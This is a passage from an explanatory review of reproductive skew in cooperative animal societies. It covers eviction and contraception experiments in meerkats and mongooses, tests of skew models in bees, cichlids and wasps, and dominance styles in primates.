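Young's results show that eviction lowers subordinates' fertility, but they do not show that the dominant benefits. Dominants tend to raise fewer or lighter pups when subordinates breed, but that could be because a dominant who is old or in poor condition raises fewer pups and is also less able to stop others from breeding.

Bell, Cant and colleagues (2014), in *Suppressing subordinate reproduction provides benefits to dominants in cooperative societies of meerkats*, avoided this problem by using contraceptives to stop subordinates from breeding. They studied 12 wild groups in South Africa. In the first year, they gave every subordinate female over 180 days old in six groups a contraceptive injection every 90 days, and gave those in the other six groups salt water. In the second year, they swapped the treatments. No female on the contraceptive conceived, while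 14 of the 38 control females did in each year. The experiment covered 59 breeding attempts by dominants.

Dominants attacked the treated subordinates less, let them come closer and interrupted their foraging less often. Dominants were also less likely to evict them (P = 0.004). Fewer evictions left more female helpers per pup, and treated females brought the pups more food. The dominants caught more food per minute and gained more weight during pregnancy. Their pups were heavier when they first left the burrow and grew faster afterwards.

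The pups were heavier even though the contraceptive left fewer subordinate females producing milk. Some subordinates suckle the dominant's pups, which helps those pups grow. A dominant therefore loses some of this help when subordinates do not breed, but in this experiment she gained more than she lost.

The contraceptive spared the dominant both the harm that subordinate pregnancies do to her and the effort of preventing them. The results therefore measure what a dominant would gain if her subordinates were suppressed without any effort from her. A dominant who has to suppress them herself must gain less, and the experiment did not compare dominants who evicted subordinates with dominants who tolerated their breeding. It measured the weight and growth of pups but not how many survived to breed, although heavier pups tend to survive better and larger adults are more likely to become dominant.

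A dominant female who harasses other females may also lose some of their help, even when she does not drive them away. Ben Dantzer and colleagues manipulated stress in subordinate meerkats and found that stressed females became less cooperative, while stressed males became more so, according to Nature Today's *Stressed-out meerkats less likely to help group*.

Dominant female meerkats have unusually high testosterone during pregnancy, which may also harm their pups. Duke Today (2024) describes a study of 195 meerkats in which dominant females' pups carried more gut parasites than subordinates' pups did. When researchers gave some dominant mothers a drug that limits the effects of testosterone, their pups had better immune function, so the hormones probably caused part of the harm.

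### Monopolies without open force

Meerkats avoid mating with close kin, as most cooperatively breeding birds do. *Male immigration triggers increased growth in subordinate female meerkats* reports that subordinates seldom breed with members of the group they were born in, though some mate with males roving from other groups. Subordinate females grow faster after new males join, apparently because the arrival of possible mates prompts them to prepare for competition. Part of what looks like suppression in a stable family group may therefore be a lack of anyone to mate with.

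A lack of mates only partly explains why subordinate meerkats don't breed, since more than a third of the control females in Bell's experiment conceived within nine months. Where mates are lacking, the dominant doesn't have to expend any effort. Bell and colleagues suggest that dominants might deliberately exploit this by denying subordinates access to unrelated males, which would take less effort than attacking them.

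Naked mole-rats, burrowing African rodents, have one of the most extreme breeding monopolies of any mammal. A colony can contain hundreds of animals, but one female, the queen, bears all the young. Edwards (2022), in *For the physiology of cooperative breeding, it's time to move beyond stress*, notes that the other females typically do not ovulate. Since the 1990s, the leading explanation has been that the queen's aggression keeps their stress hormones high enough to shut down reproduction.

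That explanation is now in doubt. *Stress in an underground empire* (Medger, 2022) defends it with evidence from field studies and other social mole-rats, but acknowledges that laboratory studies had found no difference in stress hormones between breeders and non-breeders. *Social stress is unlikely to play a major role in reproductive suppression* (Hart, Bennett and Voigt, 2022) replies that stress probably does little to suppress breeding in naked mole-rats or the related Damaraland mole-rat.

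*Elevated glucocorticoid concentrations during gestation predict reduced reproductive success* points out that comparing average hormone levels can miss suppression if dominants attack only a few likely breeders, and only at certain times. Dominant meerkats do this. The argument is less convincing for naked mole-rats, because brief attacks on a few females would not easily explain why nearly all subordinate females never ovulate.

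In experiments on common marmosets, small South American monkeys, a dominant female's scent stopped subordinates from ovulating only if they knew her. A chemical that directly blocked ovulation should work no matter which dominant female produced it. Subordinates that could see their dominant but not smell her also remained suppressed. *Female Chemical Signalling Underlying Reproduction in Mammals* therefore suggests that subordinates learn to associate a particular female's scent with how she treats them. If the scent works as a threat, subordinates may be suppressing their own ovulation.

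Successful threats are hard to observe, and researchers have looked for them most thoroughly in banded mongooses.

### Do mongooses hold back to avoid eviction?

The restraint model assumes that subordinate breeding harms the dominant female, that she evicts subordinates who breed, and that subordinates hold back from breeding as a result. Cant, Hodge and colleagues (2010) tested all three assumptions in *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)*, using more than 12 years of data from Uganda, where each group has one to five older, dominant females.

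The harm to dominants depended on how many other females bred. Pups spend up to a month in an underground den, and a litter was more likely to survive this period when more females had contributed to it. After the pups emerged, they competed for food, and survival fell when many females had bred. DNA tests on 65 litters showed that this harmed the dominants' own pups. The average mother raised the most pups when two to seven females bred, so a dominant benefits when some other females breed, but not when too many do.

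The second assumption also held. The team recorded 31 evictions, which removed 186 females, about six at a time. Evictions were much more likely when the group contained many potential breeders, and pregnant subordinates were more likely than others to be evicted. In nine of the evictions, none of the females returned, and the number of adult females in the group fell from about nine to four.

The third assumption failed. The threat of eviction should have deterred subordinates most in groups with many females, where eviction was most likely, but they bred just as often there as in other groups. This test would not detect subordinates that held back equally in every group, but an average of 71% of adult females bred in each attempt, so there cannot have been much restraint. Females that had returned from eviction also did not breed less in the next attempt.

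One reason may be that a subordinate can try to breed and give up the litter only if the dominants drive her out. Of 32 females that were pregnant when evicted and later rejoined, 25 had aborted before the group took them back.

These abortions might be a strategy for getting back into the group or a side effect of stress. The University of Helsinki's *Mongoose females compete over reproduction* describes evidence that females were less likely to carry a pregnancy to term if they were young, in poor condition or carrying small fetuses. Ending such a pregnancy could save energy for a better attempt, which makes a strategy plausible. But a stressed female in poor condition might also lose her litter without gaining anything.

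Dominants often fail to single out the breeders when they evict subordinates, which gives subordinates another reason to breed. Suppose each of six subordinates gains one offspring by breeding and loses three if evicted. Each female that breeds adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the dominants will evict all six. The added risk takes away 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 of her expected offspring, less than the one she gains, so she does better by breeding whatever the others do. If all six breed, the chance of eviction reaches 60%, and each can expect a net change of 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.8 offspring. They would all do better if none of them bred, but none gains by holding back alone.

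If the dominants always evicted the females that bred, and only those females, breeding would be worth 1 − 3 = −2 and none of the six would breed. These numbers are invented, but Cant and colleagues found the same kind of dilemma in a model with two subordinates. Their model also helps explain why the threat works in coral gobies. Each goby monitors the fish ranked immediately below it, so it knows which one to punish.

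### Why mongooses evict in groups

The threat of eviction might make subordinates work harder even if it does not stop them from breeding. Thompson, Marshall and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Reproductive competition triggers mass eviction in cooperative banded mongooses*, using a longer run of data from the same population. They compared it with two other explanations for eviction, that dominants evict competitors and that they evict relatives to spread the family's genes to other groups. The data covered 496 breeding attempts and 47 evictions, which expelled 457 animals.

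The number of breeding females best predicted when an eviction would occur. Poor helping did not predict evictions, and there was little sign that helping improved afterwards. Evictions were also no more likely when group members were closely related, although they should have been if dominants were trying to spread their genes.

In cichlid fish, by contrast, dominants become more aggressive towards a helper that researchers have prevented from helping, and it then helps more. Thompson and colleagues think mongooses fail to enforce work for the same reasons they fail to enforce restraint. A hard-working mongoose may still suffer a mass eviction because others were idle, and many victims return anyway. In 47% of evictions, the group eventually took back every victim.

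In 22 of the 47 mass evictions, the group expelled males alongside females, most often when it contained many breeding males. Losing several females leaves the remaining males with fewer possible mates, which may explain why they expel their rivals then.

Evicting other females appears to harm a dominant female mongoose's own pups. *The cost of dominance* (Bell, Nichols and colleagues, 2012) studied the offspring of females that evicted others. These mothers had lighter pups and fewer pups that survived to adulthood, according to EarthSky's *For female mongooses, being a dominant breeder has costs*. Matt Bell, who led the study, inferred that letting subordinates breed must be even worse for dominants. That is likely if natural selection has shaped eviction, but the comparison cannot prove it, because dominants evict when competition is most intense, and intense competition could harm their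 pups whether or not they evict anyone.

Among banded mongooses, dominant males control breeding more successfully than dominant females do. The three oldest males sire 85% of the young on average, but younger males sometimes mate when the dominants are not guarding a female. According to *Strategic use of male alternative reproductive tactics*, published in February 2025, males in other cooperative mammals usually sneak matings between groups, while male banded mongooses also do so within their own. A dominant male cannot fully exclude his rivals because he has several females to guard.

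### Killing whole litters

Females that are not deterred by eviction may still respond to the threat of infanticide. Most females in a banded mongoose group give birth on the same day, in the same den. Cant, Nichols and colleagues (2014), in *Policing of reproduction by hidden threats in a cooperative mammal*, suspected that they do this to protect their pups, because a female who might have pups in the shared litter risks killing her own if she attacks it.

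To test this, the team used contraceptives over seven years to control which females in 11 groups could contribute to a litter. Michael Cant described the treatments and results in Gizmodo's *The Law That Forces Mongooses to Give Birth on the Same Day*.

| Females able to breed | What happened to the pups |
|---|---|
| Dominants only | All survived their first week |
| One dominant only | The litter died within a couple of days |
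| Subordinates only | The litter died within the first couple of days |

Cant concluded that dominants kill litters to which they have not contributed, whereas subordinates do not. Comparing the first and third treatments gives the stronger evidence, because litters survived when the subordinates had no pups in them but died when the dominants had none. The loss of the single dominant's litter is weaker evidence, because litters with few mothers often die in the den anyway, though that pattern may itself result from infanticide, since fewer mothers means more females with no pups to lose.

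These results leave the 2010 conclusion about eviction intact, but they reveal another threat. Subordinates respond to it mainly by giving birth at the same time as the dominants. The closest evidence of restraint in the mongoose studies is that few subordinates bred in the next attempt after losing their litters. But those females had already bred, so they were reacting to punishment rather than holding back in advance. The 2016 study does not change the 2010 conclusion either, because it tested what triggers evictions, not whether subordinates hold back to avoid them.

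The experiment shows why a lack of visible violence is poor evidence of a peaceful society. When births are synchronised, dominants rarely have a reason to kill, and breeding looks egalitarian. But the threat of killing still affects when every female gives birth. It doesn't produce high skew because synchronised births make it dangerous for dominants to punish subordinates.

Infanticide by females is also hard to observe in the field. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free-Ranging Dog* (Vanderheyden, Chaignon and colleagues, 2025) reports one case and attributes it to competition for resources. A single killing shows that the behaviour occurs in these dogs, but not how often or whether other females change their breeding because of it.

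### Why lionesses share breeding

Female African lions breed much more equally. Packer, Pusey and Eberly (2001), in *Egalitarianism in female African lions*, found that companions in the same pride consistently raise similar numbers of surviving offspring. They said lionesses cannot control one another because fights are very dangerous and females have little access to each other's newborn cubs. They also argued that a lioness has no incentive to stop her companions from breeding, because she depends on them to defend the territory and does better when they breed at the same time as she does.

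The danger of fighting cannot by itself explain why lionesses share breeding more equally than male lions do, because the males are also well armed. In *A Molecular Genetic Analysis of Kinship and Cooperation in African Lions*, Packer, Gilbert and colleagues (1991) used genetic paternity tests to show that breeding becomes more unequal as male coalitions grow. Males act as non-breeding helpers only in coalitions of close relatives, as the concession model would predict. But males can compete by keeping rivals away from a fertile female, whereas a lioness trying to reduce another's breeding would have to attack her or her cubs.

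Limited access to newborns helps to explain why lionesses differ from mongooses. Female mongooses share a den, so dominant females can reach all the pups. They cannot tell whose pups are whose when births coincide, but they can kill an entire litter when they know that none of it is theirs. Infanticide is harder for a lioness because she would first have to get to the cubs, though this would not prevent her from driving a pregnant companion out of the pride.

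Meerkats and mongooses evict females even though they need companions, so that need alone may not explain why a lioness doesn't. The crucial difference may be whether females without young help raise those of others. A subordinate meerkat that cannot breed brings more food to the dominant's pups, but a lioness contributes to communal care only when she has cubs of her own. Stopping her from breeding would therefore remove a competitor's cubs but also the care she would have provided.

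Packer, Pusey and Eberly regarded this behaviour as a result of lionesses' equality, so it cannot fully explain how that equality arose, though it could help to maintain it. The University of Guelph's *The Secret Lives of Serengeti Lions* (2026) describes how large prides continue to thrive in the Serengeti. This fits the view that lionesses benefit from companions, but it does not explain why they let those companions breed. A contraception experiment like the one on meerkats would be a more direct test. If lionesses have no incentive to suppress one another, preventing some from breeding should leave the others' cubs no better off, and perhaps worse off.

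## Do real animals share reproduction as the models predict?

Most tests of skew models look for correlations within a species. A biologist uses genetic tests to find out which animals bred in each group, then checks whether skew varies with relatedness, strength or the group's output. The main models predict different correlations. *Tug-of-war over reproduction in a social bee* (Langer, Hogendoorn and Keller, 2004) summarises these predictions. Each row of the table holds everything else constant.

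| If this increases | Concession model | Restraint model | Tug-of-war model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Skew rises | Skew falls | Skew stays the same or falls |
| Subordinate's success alone | Skew falls | Skew rises | Skew stays the same |
| Benefit of breeding together | Skew rises | Skew falls | Skew stays the same |

In every row of the table, a rise, a fall and no change each fit at least one model. Many researchers list all the predictions and favour the model with the most matches. Nonacs and Hager object that this often favours the model that makes the fewest specific predictions. A study too small to detect a relationship will appear to support the tug-of-war model, because that model is consistent with finding no relationship in all three rows.

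Some results could hardly have counted against the theory. In the beetle *Parastizopus armaticeps*, females that breed together share reproduction at random, and larger females have no advantage. This fits a concession model in which nobody competes, but if larger females had bred more, the result would have fitted a tug-of-war model.

A better test is to estimate what each animal could have raised alone, which sets the limits pmin and pmax. Under every model, a subordinate that gets less than pmin should leave, so finding many that stay would count against all the models. Few biologists have managed to make these estimates. Experiments are also more informative than correlations, because a researcher can change one condition and see whether skew changes.

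### Counting the correlations

Nonacs and Hager collected the correlations that biologists had measured within populations.

| Factor compared with skew | Correlations measured | Not statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 27 | 21 |
| Competitive ability, including aggression | 18 | 13 |
| Group productivity or outside options | 18 | 15 |

Of 45 correlations involving relatedness or competitive ability, 34 were not significant. Of the 11 significant ones, seven were negative and four were positive. About two of 45 would be significant by chance alone, so these factors probably matter in some species, but not in a consistent direction.

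The missing correlations also support contradictory conclusions. Finding that competitive ability has no effect on shares favours the concession model, but finding that productivity and outside options have no effect favours the tug-of-war model. Nonacs and Hager concluded that animals do not continually monitor these factors and adjust their shares to match, and considered this a strong rejection of all the existing models as explanations of sharing within groups.

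However, a correlation that is not significant may still be real. A 2023 review counted results and found the same pattern as Nonacs and Hager, with 31 of 45 studies reporting no correlation between relatedness and skew. But for 16 studies, the reviewers could also calculate the size of the effect as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The mean was 0.53 (P = 0.011), so skew was about half a standard deviation higher among closer relatives. Even the ten of these studies that had reported no significant correlation averaged 0.41.

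A researcher comparing close relatives with distant ones would need nearly 60 groups of each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.53, so many of the null results could come from small samples. The average effect is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.0, and the 29 studies that reported too little detail to include may have found weaker effects.

The concession model predicts higher skew among relatives, as the review's introduction says, but the review's discussion treats this result as evidence against the model. This is apparently because the review's equations use one symbol for both skew and the subordinate's share, which falls as skew rises. The review also reports that 68% of results matched the tug-of-war model, 26% the concession model and 18% the restraint model. This count has the weakness Nonacs and Hager identified, since it credits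 the tug-of-war model with most findings of no correlation.

The review has less evidence on outside options than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, better outside options went with lower skew or made no difference. But the results section lists only nine cases, with similar numbers of positive, negative and null findings. These are too few and too mixed to show whether subordinates with better outside options get a larger share of reproduction.

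### Bees with and without spare nest sites

Two experiments addressed that question directly by changing subordinates' outside options and then using genetic tests to identify which animals had bred. These are the two experiments whose results Cant and Johnstone's threat model could explain.

Langer and colleagues studied *Exoneura nigrescens*, an Australian bee whose females nest alone or in small groups inside dead flower stalks. The team removed all the spare stalks from two plots and placed ten empty stalks near each nest in two others. Females stayed in 26 of 66 nests in the plots without spare stalks, but in only 11 of 78 in the plots with them. Spare stalks made females less likely to stay, but reproductive skew did not differ between the treatments (P = 0.70).

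This comparison included only 16 nests, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of outside options. If half the nests came from each treatment, the difference had to be about 1.5 standard deviations for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is nearly three times the average effect of relatedness in the 2023 review.

The same team's test of group productivity is more convincing. They moved nests to plots with many or few flowers. Two females raised 3.4 times as many young as one where flowers were plentiful, but only 1.1 times as many where flowers were scarce. The bees apparently responded to the difference, because 20 of 42 nests in the rich plots had more than one female, compared with 14 of 61 in the poor plots. But skew was about the same in the rich and poor plots (P = 0.40).

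The models predict extreme shares in the rich plots. If a lone dominant's output is set at 1, k is 3.4. A subordinate should stay without breeding whenever k is at least xd + xs/r. With a relatedness of 0.52, that threshold is at most 1 + 1/0.52 = 2.9, so the concession model predicts that the dominant will have all the young. In the restraint model, the largest share a dominant would let the subordinate take is at least (3.4 − 1 − 0.52)/(3.4 × 0.48) = 1.15, which is more than all the young, so the subordinate could take everything. Actual skew was far from complete, and even a small sample can count against predictions this extreme.

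Langer and colleagues also varied relatedness. Some vials held ten nestmates each, and others held ten females from ten different nests. The females were then allowed to found new nests nearby. Those that nested together had an average relatedness of 0.51 in the first treatment and 0.08 in the second. Skew was lower among the relatives, the opposite of what the concession model predicts. Pairs of relatives raised an average of 7.2 young, compared with 4.0 for the other pairs.

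The tug-of-war model predicts both results, because relatives waste less on competition. For evenly matched pairs, it predicts that if the relatives raised 7.2 young, the others would raise about 5.1. They raised only 4.0, but the samples are too small to show a clear difference from the prediction.

Females from different nests also seldom nested together. They founded five joint nests and 52 single ones, while nestmates founded 33 joint nests and 30 single ones. This is further evidence against the concession model, in which relatedness does not affect whether a pair can form. However, the nestmates were both related and familiar with one another, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

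### Cichlids with somewhere to breed

In *Cichlids do not adjust reproductive skew to the availability of independent breeding*, Heg, Bergmüller and colleagues (2006) describe the second experiment on *Neolamprologus pulcher*. They set up 32 groups in a large tank, each with a breeding pair and two unrelated helpers. Only the helpers could swim through slots into a neighbouring compartment. In half of the sections, this compartment contained flowerpot halves, which the fish need to lay eggs. After 23 days, the team moved the pots to the other sections for another 23 days.

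Some helpers moved out and bred when there were pots next door. The concession model predicts that breeders would have offered those helpers more of the breeding at home. Genetic tests on 1,185 young showed no significant change in the proportion that helpers fathered (P = 0.48). Helpers fathered 3.8% of the young without pots next door and 7.8% with them, but the second figure falls to 3.5% if one brood of 30, all fathered by a single helper, is excluded.

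Helpers had young in only 10 of the 44 broods, so this test, too, could have missed a moderate effect. The helpers may also have been too little use for the breeders to let them reproduce in return for staying. Help may matter less in a tank with daily food than in a lake full of predators.

Larger male helpers were more likely to breed (P = 0.041), as the tug-of-war model would predict if size helps them compete. The relationship weakened after the team accounted for the treatment and the time each helper spent in its group (P = 0.12). Breeding males would find it difficult to control reproduction completely, because a helper can dart to the entrance of the shelter and release sperm over the eggs.

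### When a parasite takes over the nest

Skew models are hard to test clearly in wasps because relatedness usually varies too little among groups and competitive ability is hard to measure. In *Using social parasitism to test reproductive skew models*, Green, Cant and Field (2014) found a natural experiment that changes both. The wasp *Polistes semenowi* invades the nests of the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*, replaces the dominant female and makes the remaining females raise its young. The subordinates then have a dominant that is stronger than the old one and unrelated to them.

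The models predict opposite changes in skew. If dominants concede breeding, the parasite should have to concede more than a relative would, so skew should fall. If the wasps compete, the stronger parasite should take more, so skew should rise.

Green and colleagues matched 30 parasitised nests in southern Spain with 30 similar unparasitised nests. They removed ten eggs from each nest to stimulate laying and collected the nests a week later. The median relatedness between a dominant and her subordinates was 0.70 on unparasitised nests and zero on parasitised ones. The dominant laid 90% of the eggs on unparasitised nests, and the parasite laid 96% on parasitised nests (P = 0.04). When the team left out one unparasitised nest with unusually low skew, the difference was no longer significant (P = 0.08).

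About three quarters of the subordinates had at least one developed egg in their ovaries, but very few had offspring in the nest. A subordinate that had accepted a small share of the breeding should not produce eggs it will not get to use. Green and colleagues think that subordinates keep trying to lay and that the dominant probably eats their eggs.

The test is less decisive than the models' opposite predictions suggest. The parasites take over shortly before the first young wasps emerge, when it may be too late for a subordinate to do well elsewhere. An unrelated subordinate with nowhere else to go needs no concession to stay, so the concession model would then predict complete skew on the parasitised nests, which is close to what Green and colleagues found. But the model would still not predict that skew rises when subordinates lose a closely related dominant, unless they had been receiving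 a concession.

The figures also cover only female offspring, because the team could not identify the mothers of 55% of the males on normal nests. The team would therefore have missed subordinates that laid mostly male eggs.

### Subordinates that should have left

Nonacs and Hager found four studies that estimated whether subordinates did better in the group than they would have elsewhere. In moorhens, pond birds whose mothers and daughters sometimes lay in the same nest, subordinates seemed to do at least as well as they would have alone. In the other three studies, subordinates often got less than the minimum share that should have kept them in the group.

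Some female acorn woodpeckers bred so little that they would apparently have done better to leave. Subordinate carpenter bees (*Xylocopa pubescens*) also got too small a share of reproduction to justify staying. For 11 wasp populations from five species, the models correctly predicted in ten cases whether females in general would nest together, because full sisters gain from cooperating even if only one of them breeds. But cousins and unrelated wasps often live in these groups too, even though they would have done better to use their outside options.

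Nonacs and Hager regard these results as a rejection of the whole theory for the species concerned. However, a subordinate may benefit later. The carpenter bees, for example, do not forage and may be waiting to inherit the nest. Inheritance does not seem to reconcile every case with the theory, though. By one estimate, subordinate paper wasps are unlikely to inherit often enough to justify joining distant relatives or strangers.

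### Can the models be defended?

In 2001, before most of these experiments, Reeve and Keller argued that concession models explained skew and aggression in small insect colonies better than any other model. They reinterpreted some results on the paper wasp *Polistes bellicosus* that had at first seemed to count against the theory as support for it. Keller's bee experiment, published three years later, supported the tug-of-war model instead.

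The best evidence for concessions in paper wasps comes from *Polistes fuscatus*. Reeve, Nonacs and colleagues reported in 2000 that skew was higher among closer relatives and in more productive groups. It was also higher among young produced late in the season, which they attributed to subordinates' shrinking chance of starting a new nest. Green and colleagues, who describe these findings, point out that subordinates might instead grow weaker as the season goes on, so that the dominant can take more.

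Researchers may also have measured the wrong traits. Many used body size as a measure of competitive ability, but Green and colleagues found that the dominant was the largest female on only 6 of 23 normal nests, about as often as expected by chance. In some wasps, the female that starts the nest usually becomes dominant. Even aggression may have little to do with breeding, since in *Polistes fuscatus* attacks were more frequent on nests where the wasps were more active in general.

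Another defence of the models is that traits they treat as independent may vary together. The 2023 review added a link between how well a subordinate would do alone and how much it helps the group. An unrelated subordinate that could raise one offspring alone, in a group that raises six, needs a sixth of the breeding to do as well by staying. A stronger subordinate might raise 1.5 alone but also help the group to raise nine, and it would still need only a sixth. If the group raised ten, the stronger subordinate's minimum share would fall to 0.15, so skew would rise even though it would do better alone than the weaker one.

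This may explain some missing or reversed correlations, but it makes the models harder to test, because their predictions then depend on a link that hardly anyone has measured. It does not explain the results of the bee and cichlid experiments, where the researchers supplied the alternatives and did not change the helpers' quality.

### Why fine adjustment might not pay

A dominant that cannot reliably recognise its relatives may do better by conceding the same number of offspring to every subordinate. In the earlier example, where a pair raises six offspring and a lone dominant raises four, an unrelated subordinate needs one offspring to stay and a half-sibling needs only 0.67. With a half-sibling, the dominant has an inclusive fitness of 5.25 if it concedes one offspring and 5.5 if it concedes the exact minimum, so recognising the half-sibling gains it 0.25. But if it mistakes a stranger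 for a half-sibling and concedes only 0.67, the stranger leaves and the dominant has four offspring instead of five. That loss cancels the gain from four correct identifications.

In 2006, Nonacs compared hypothetical wasps that adjusted skew to relatedness with others that followed a simpler rule, cooperating only with females they took to be full sisters and letting one female do all the breeding. Adjusting skew always gave higher inclusive fitness, but often by a trivial amount, so natural selection might not favour it if recognising kin itself significantly reduced fitness. Real paper wasps use the shared odour of their nest as a rough guide to kinship. This works well when most nestmates are sisters, but wasps cannot tell a sister from a cousin in the same nest by this odour alone.

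Extra nest sites affected whether Langer's bees left but not how they shared breeding, which could also be because dominants don't know what alternatives their subordinates have. Green and colleagues note that a dominant wasp rarely leaves the nest, so it may not know what is available elsewhere, and the same may be true of dominant bees.

The simple models also ignore animals other than the dominant and the subordinate. Female choice seems to cause much of the skew among male acorn woodpeckers. In the ant *Formica fusca*, the workers determine how breeding is divided among the queens. In the cichlid groups whose large helper was male, female breeders laid larger clutches if the helpers had somewhere else to breed.

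Hamilton and Heg (2007), in *Clutch-size adjustments and skew models*, modelled a female who lays extra eggs to keep a male helper in the group. Suppose the dominant male would father four young alone and the subordinate 2.5, but together they would father only six from the female's preferred clutch. The group would break up. If the female benefits from having both males, she may lay just enough extra eggs to bring the total to 6.5. This equals what the males would father separately, so there is no surplus to divide, and the subordinate gets 2.5 of the 6.5 young whether the males are brothers or strangers.

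In this model, the concession and restraint models predict the same share, and relatedness does not affect it. That could explain some of the missing correlations among males, but not why the cichlid helpers' share stayed the same, because a male that could father more young elsewhere should still get a larger share.

Nonacs also questions whether we should expect each animal to do as well as possible in its own situation. A gene that makes a subordinate compete harder may be passed on to offspring that become dominants, and a gene that suits a rich habitat may end up in a poor one. He simulated populations of 480 individuals over 5,000 generations. Genes for competing and conceding passed through both roles and, in many runs, through habitats where helpers were more or less valuable. Selection then favours the genes that do best on average, so some subordinates may do worse than they would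 have alone. His results suggest that this conflict between roles matters most when subordinates outnumber dominants.

### Where the models do better

The theory better explains differences between populations and species. In 1995, Reeve and Keller compared mother–daughter groups with groups of females from one generation. The concession model predicts higher skew in the mother–daughter groups, and this held in 16 of 17 species of ants, bees and wasps, counting ties as successes. They found a similar pattern in 22 species of birds and mammals. All 13 species that breed only in parent–offspring groups had complete skew, but a shortage of unrelated mates could produce the same result.

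Nonacs and Hager report a similar pattern in comparisons of bird populations. Pukekos, a kind of swamphen, had higher skew in the population where it was harder to nest alone. That population also had more closely related groups, so either factor could be responsible. A 2009 analysis of 30 sets of birds that breed together, half of them female and half male, also found higher skew where relatedness was higher.

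White-winged choughs, an Australian bird, fit the concession model less well. After a severe drought, their groups contained fewer relatives and skew fell, as the model predicts when relatedness drops. But the drought should also have made it harder to breed alone, which should have raised skew, unless it hurt groups just as badly.

The evidence that constraint and control matter is stronger than the evidence for the exact shares the models predict. Langer's bees stayed in their nests more often when they had nowhere else to go. In another cichlid experiment, published by Dik Heg and Ian Hamilton in 2008, skew was higher when the breeding sites were closer together, which made it easier for the dominant to interfere with the subordinate. The animals could behave in these ways without calculating what a particular partner would accept.

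In the ant *Leptothorax acervorum*, the theory may be right about populations but wrong about individual groups. Queens share breeding more evenly in populations where they are less closely related. But within each population, skew varies little and does not respond to changes in the environment, which suggests that the difference between populations is inherited. Selection could have produced a level of sharing that suits the usual conditions in each place without giving queens the ability to adjust it to their particular partners.

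## Why are some primate societies tolerant and others despotic?

The socioecological model is the best-known attempt to explain why females in some primate species have strict rank orders while females in others hardly rank. It starts from how food is distributed. It mostly concerns everyday behaviour, whereas skew theory concerns how breeding is divided. But in both theories, a subordinate's position depends on what she would lose by leaving and on whether the dominants need her.

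### From food to rank

In 1980, the primatologist Richard Wrangham argued that food limits how many young a female can raise, while access to females limits how many a male can father, so explanations of primate groups should start with females. He thought related females live together because they can jointly defend good feeding sites against other groups. Carel van Schaik revised the argument in 1989, giving more weight to predators, which make living alone dangerous, and to competition among females in the same group.

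*Rates of agonism among female primates* explains that animals competing for food are expected to fight over it only when it is valuable and a few of them can keep it from the rest. A small tree full of ripe fruit meets these conditions, but leaves scattered through a forest do not.

Where females can monopolise food, high rank brings more of it. A female with allies wins more fights, and relatives are the most reliable allies, so she does best to stay in the group where she was born. Families support their own members, so a steep rank order forms. Where females cannot monopolise food, rank and allies bring them little, so ranks stay weak and a female loses less by moving to another group.

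*How socio-ecological factors influence the differentiation of social relationships* compares two species of squirrel monkey that have similar diets and group sizes. *Saimiri oerstedii* females rely on small food patches that are not worth defending, and each treats the others much the same. *Saimiri sciureus* females form coalitions to defend larger patches against other group members, and they have much stronger relationships with coalition partners than with other females.

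Fights with neighbouring groups should have the opposite effect. *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*, which applies the model to elephants, notes that they should favour large groups of related females with fairly equal relationships. In 1997, Sterck and colleagues combined the two kinds of competition in one model.

| Fights over food within the group | Fights over food between groups | Expected relationships among females |
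|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Weak ranks; females often leave |
| Strong | Weak | Steep ranks based on family; despotic |
| Strong | Strong | Ranks based on family, but tolerant |
| Weak | Strong | Weak ranks; females stay |

The third row depends on van Schaik's argument that dominants who need other group members must tolerate them more. Suppose a group can hold a tree with 60 fruits only if its low-ranking females help fight off the neighbours. A dominant who takes 30 fruits and leaves 30 does well. If she takes 55, the others may stop fighting, and the group would then lose the tree. She cannot force them to fight, so they have leverage over her.

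Low-ranking females could also limit a dominant's demands by leaving, but this option is weakest where they most need it. The food patches that make high rank valuable also make relatives valuable as allies, and a female who leaves loses their support. In the socioecological model, harsh treatment and poor prospects elsewhere therefore both result partly from the food supply, whereas in skew theory poor prospects elsewhere let a dominant take more. A correlation between harsh treatment and poor prospects would fit either account.

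*Evolution of Multilevel Social Systems in Nonhuman Primates and Humans* describes how later versions of the model added infanticide and sexual coercion by males to the pressures that shape groups. In these versions, a female might stay in a group, or move to another, for protection instead of food.

### Despotic and tolerant macaques

Macaques offer a good test because their societies differ in tolerance but are alike in many other ways. *Tolerant macaque species are less impulsive and reactive* describes up to 23 species, most of which eat mainly fruit. Macaques live in groups with several adults of each sex, males leave when they mature, and females stay with their relatives. The primatologist Bernard Thierry and his colleagues arranged the species on a four-grade scale from despotic to tolerant.

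The scale combines several kinds of behaviour. Female rhesus macaques, in the most despotic grade, follow strict rules of submission and rarely reconcile after a conflict, whereas female Tonkean macaques, in the most tolerant grade, often counter-attack and frequently reconcile (Spicher, Huchard and Lukas, 2026, *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups*). Despotic macaques also tend to favour their relatives more strongly. However, *Emergent Patterns of Social Affiliation in Primates, a Model* reports that aggression is less frequent in despotic species and that females stay farther apart.

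Thierry argued that ancestry explains these styles better than diet does. *Emergent Patterns* classifies 12 species, which the next table groups by the main branches of the macaque family tree.

| Branch | Despotic | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus and relatives | Rhesus, Japanese, long-tailed | None |
| Lion-tailed and relatives | Pigtailed | Lion-tailed, crested, Tonkean |
| Bonnet and relatives | Tibetan, Assamese | Bonnet |
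| Other species | None | Barbary, stumptailed |

All three species in the rhesus branch are despotic, although their habitats range from tropical mangroves to snowy Japanese mountains. The other two main branches are mixed, so ancestry does not determine style. Still, the six despotic species are not independent pieces of evidence, since rhesus and Japanese macaques probably inherited much of their behaviour from the same ancestor. "Fruit-eater" is also a crude description of a diet, because the socioecological model concerns the size and spacing of food patches, which can differ greatly between two fruit-eating species.

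Spicher and colleagues found some effect of ancestry on the steepness of female hierarchies in a wider sample of monkeys and apes. They used Pagel's λ, a statistic that is near 0 when related species are no more alike than unrelated ones and near 1 when their similarity closely follows the family tree. λ was 0.81 for females (P = 0.010), but a second statistic gave a weaker result (P = 0.066), and male hierarchies showed no clear effect. Related species also tend to have groups of similar size, which could explain part of the resemblance.

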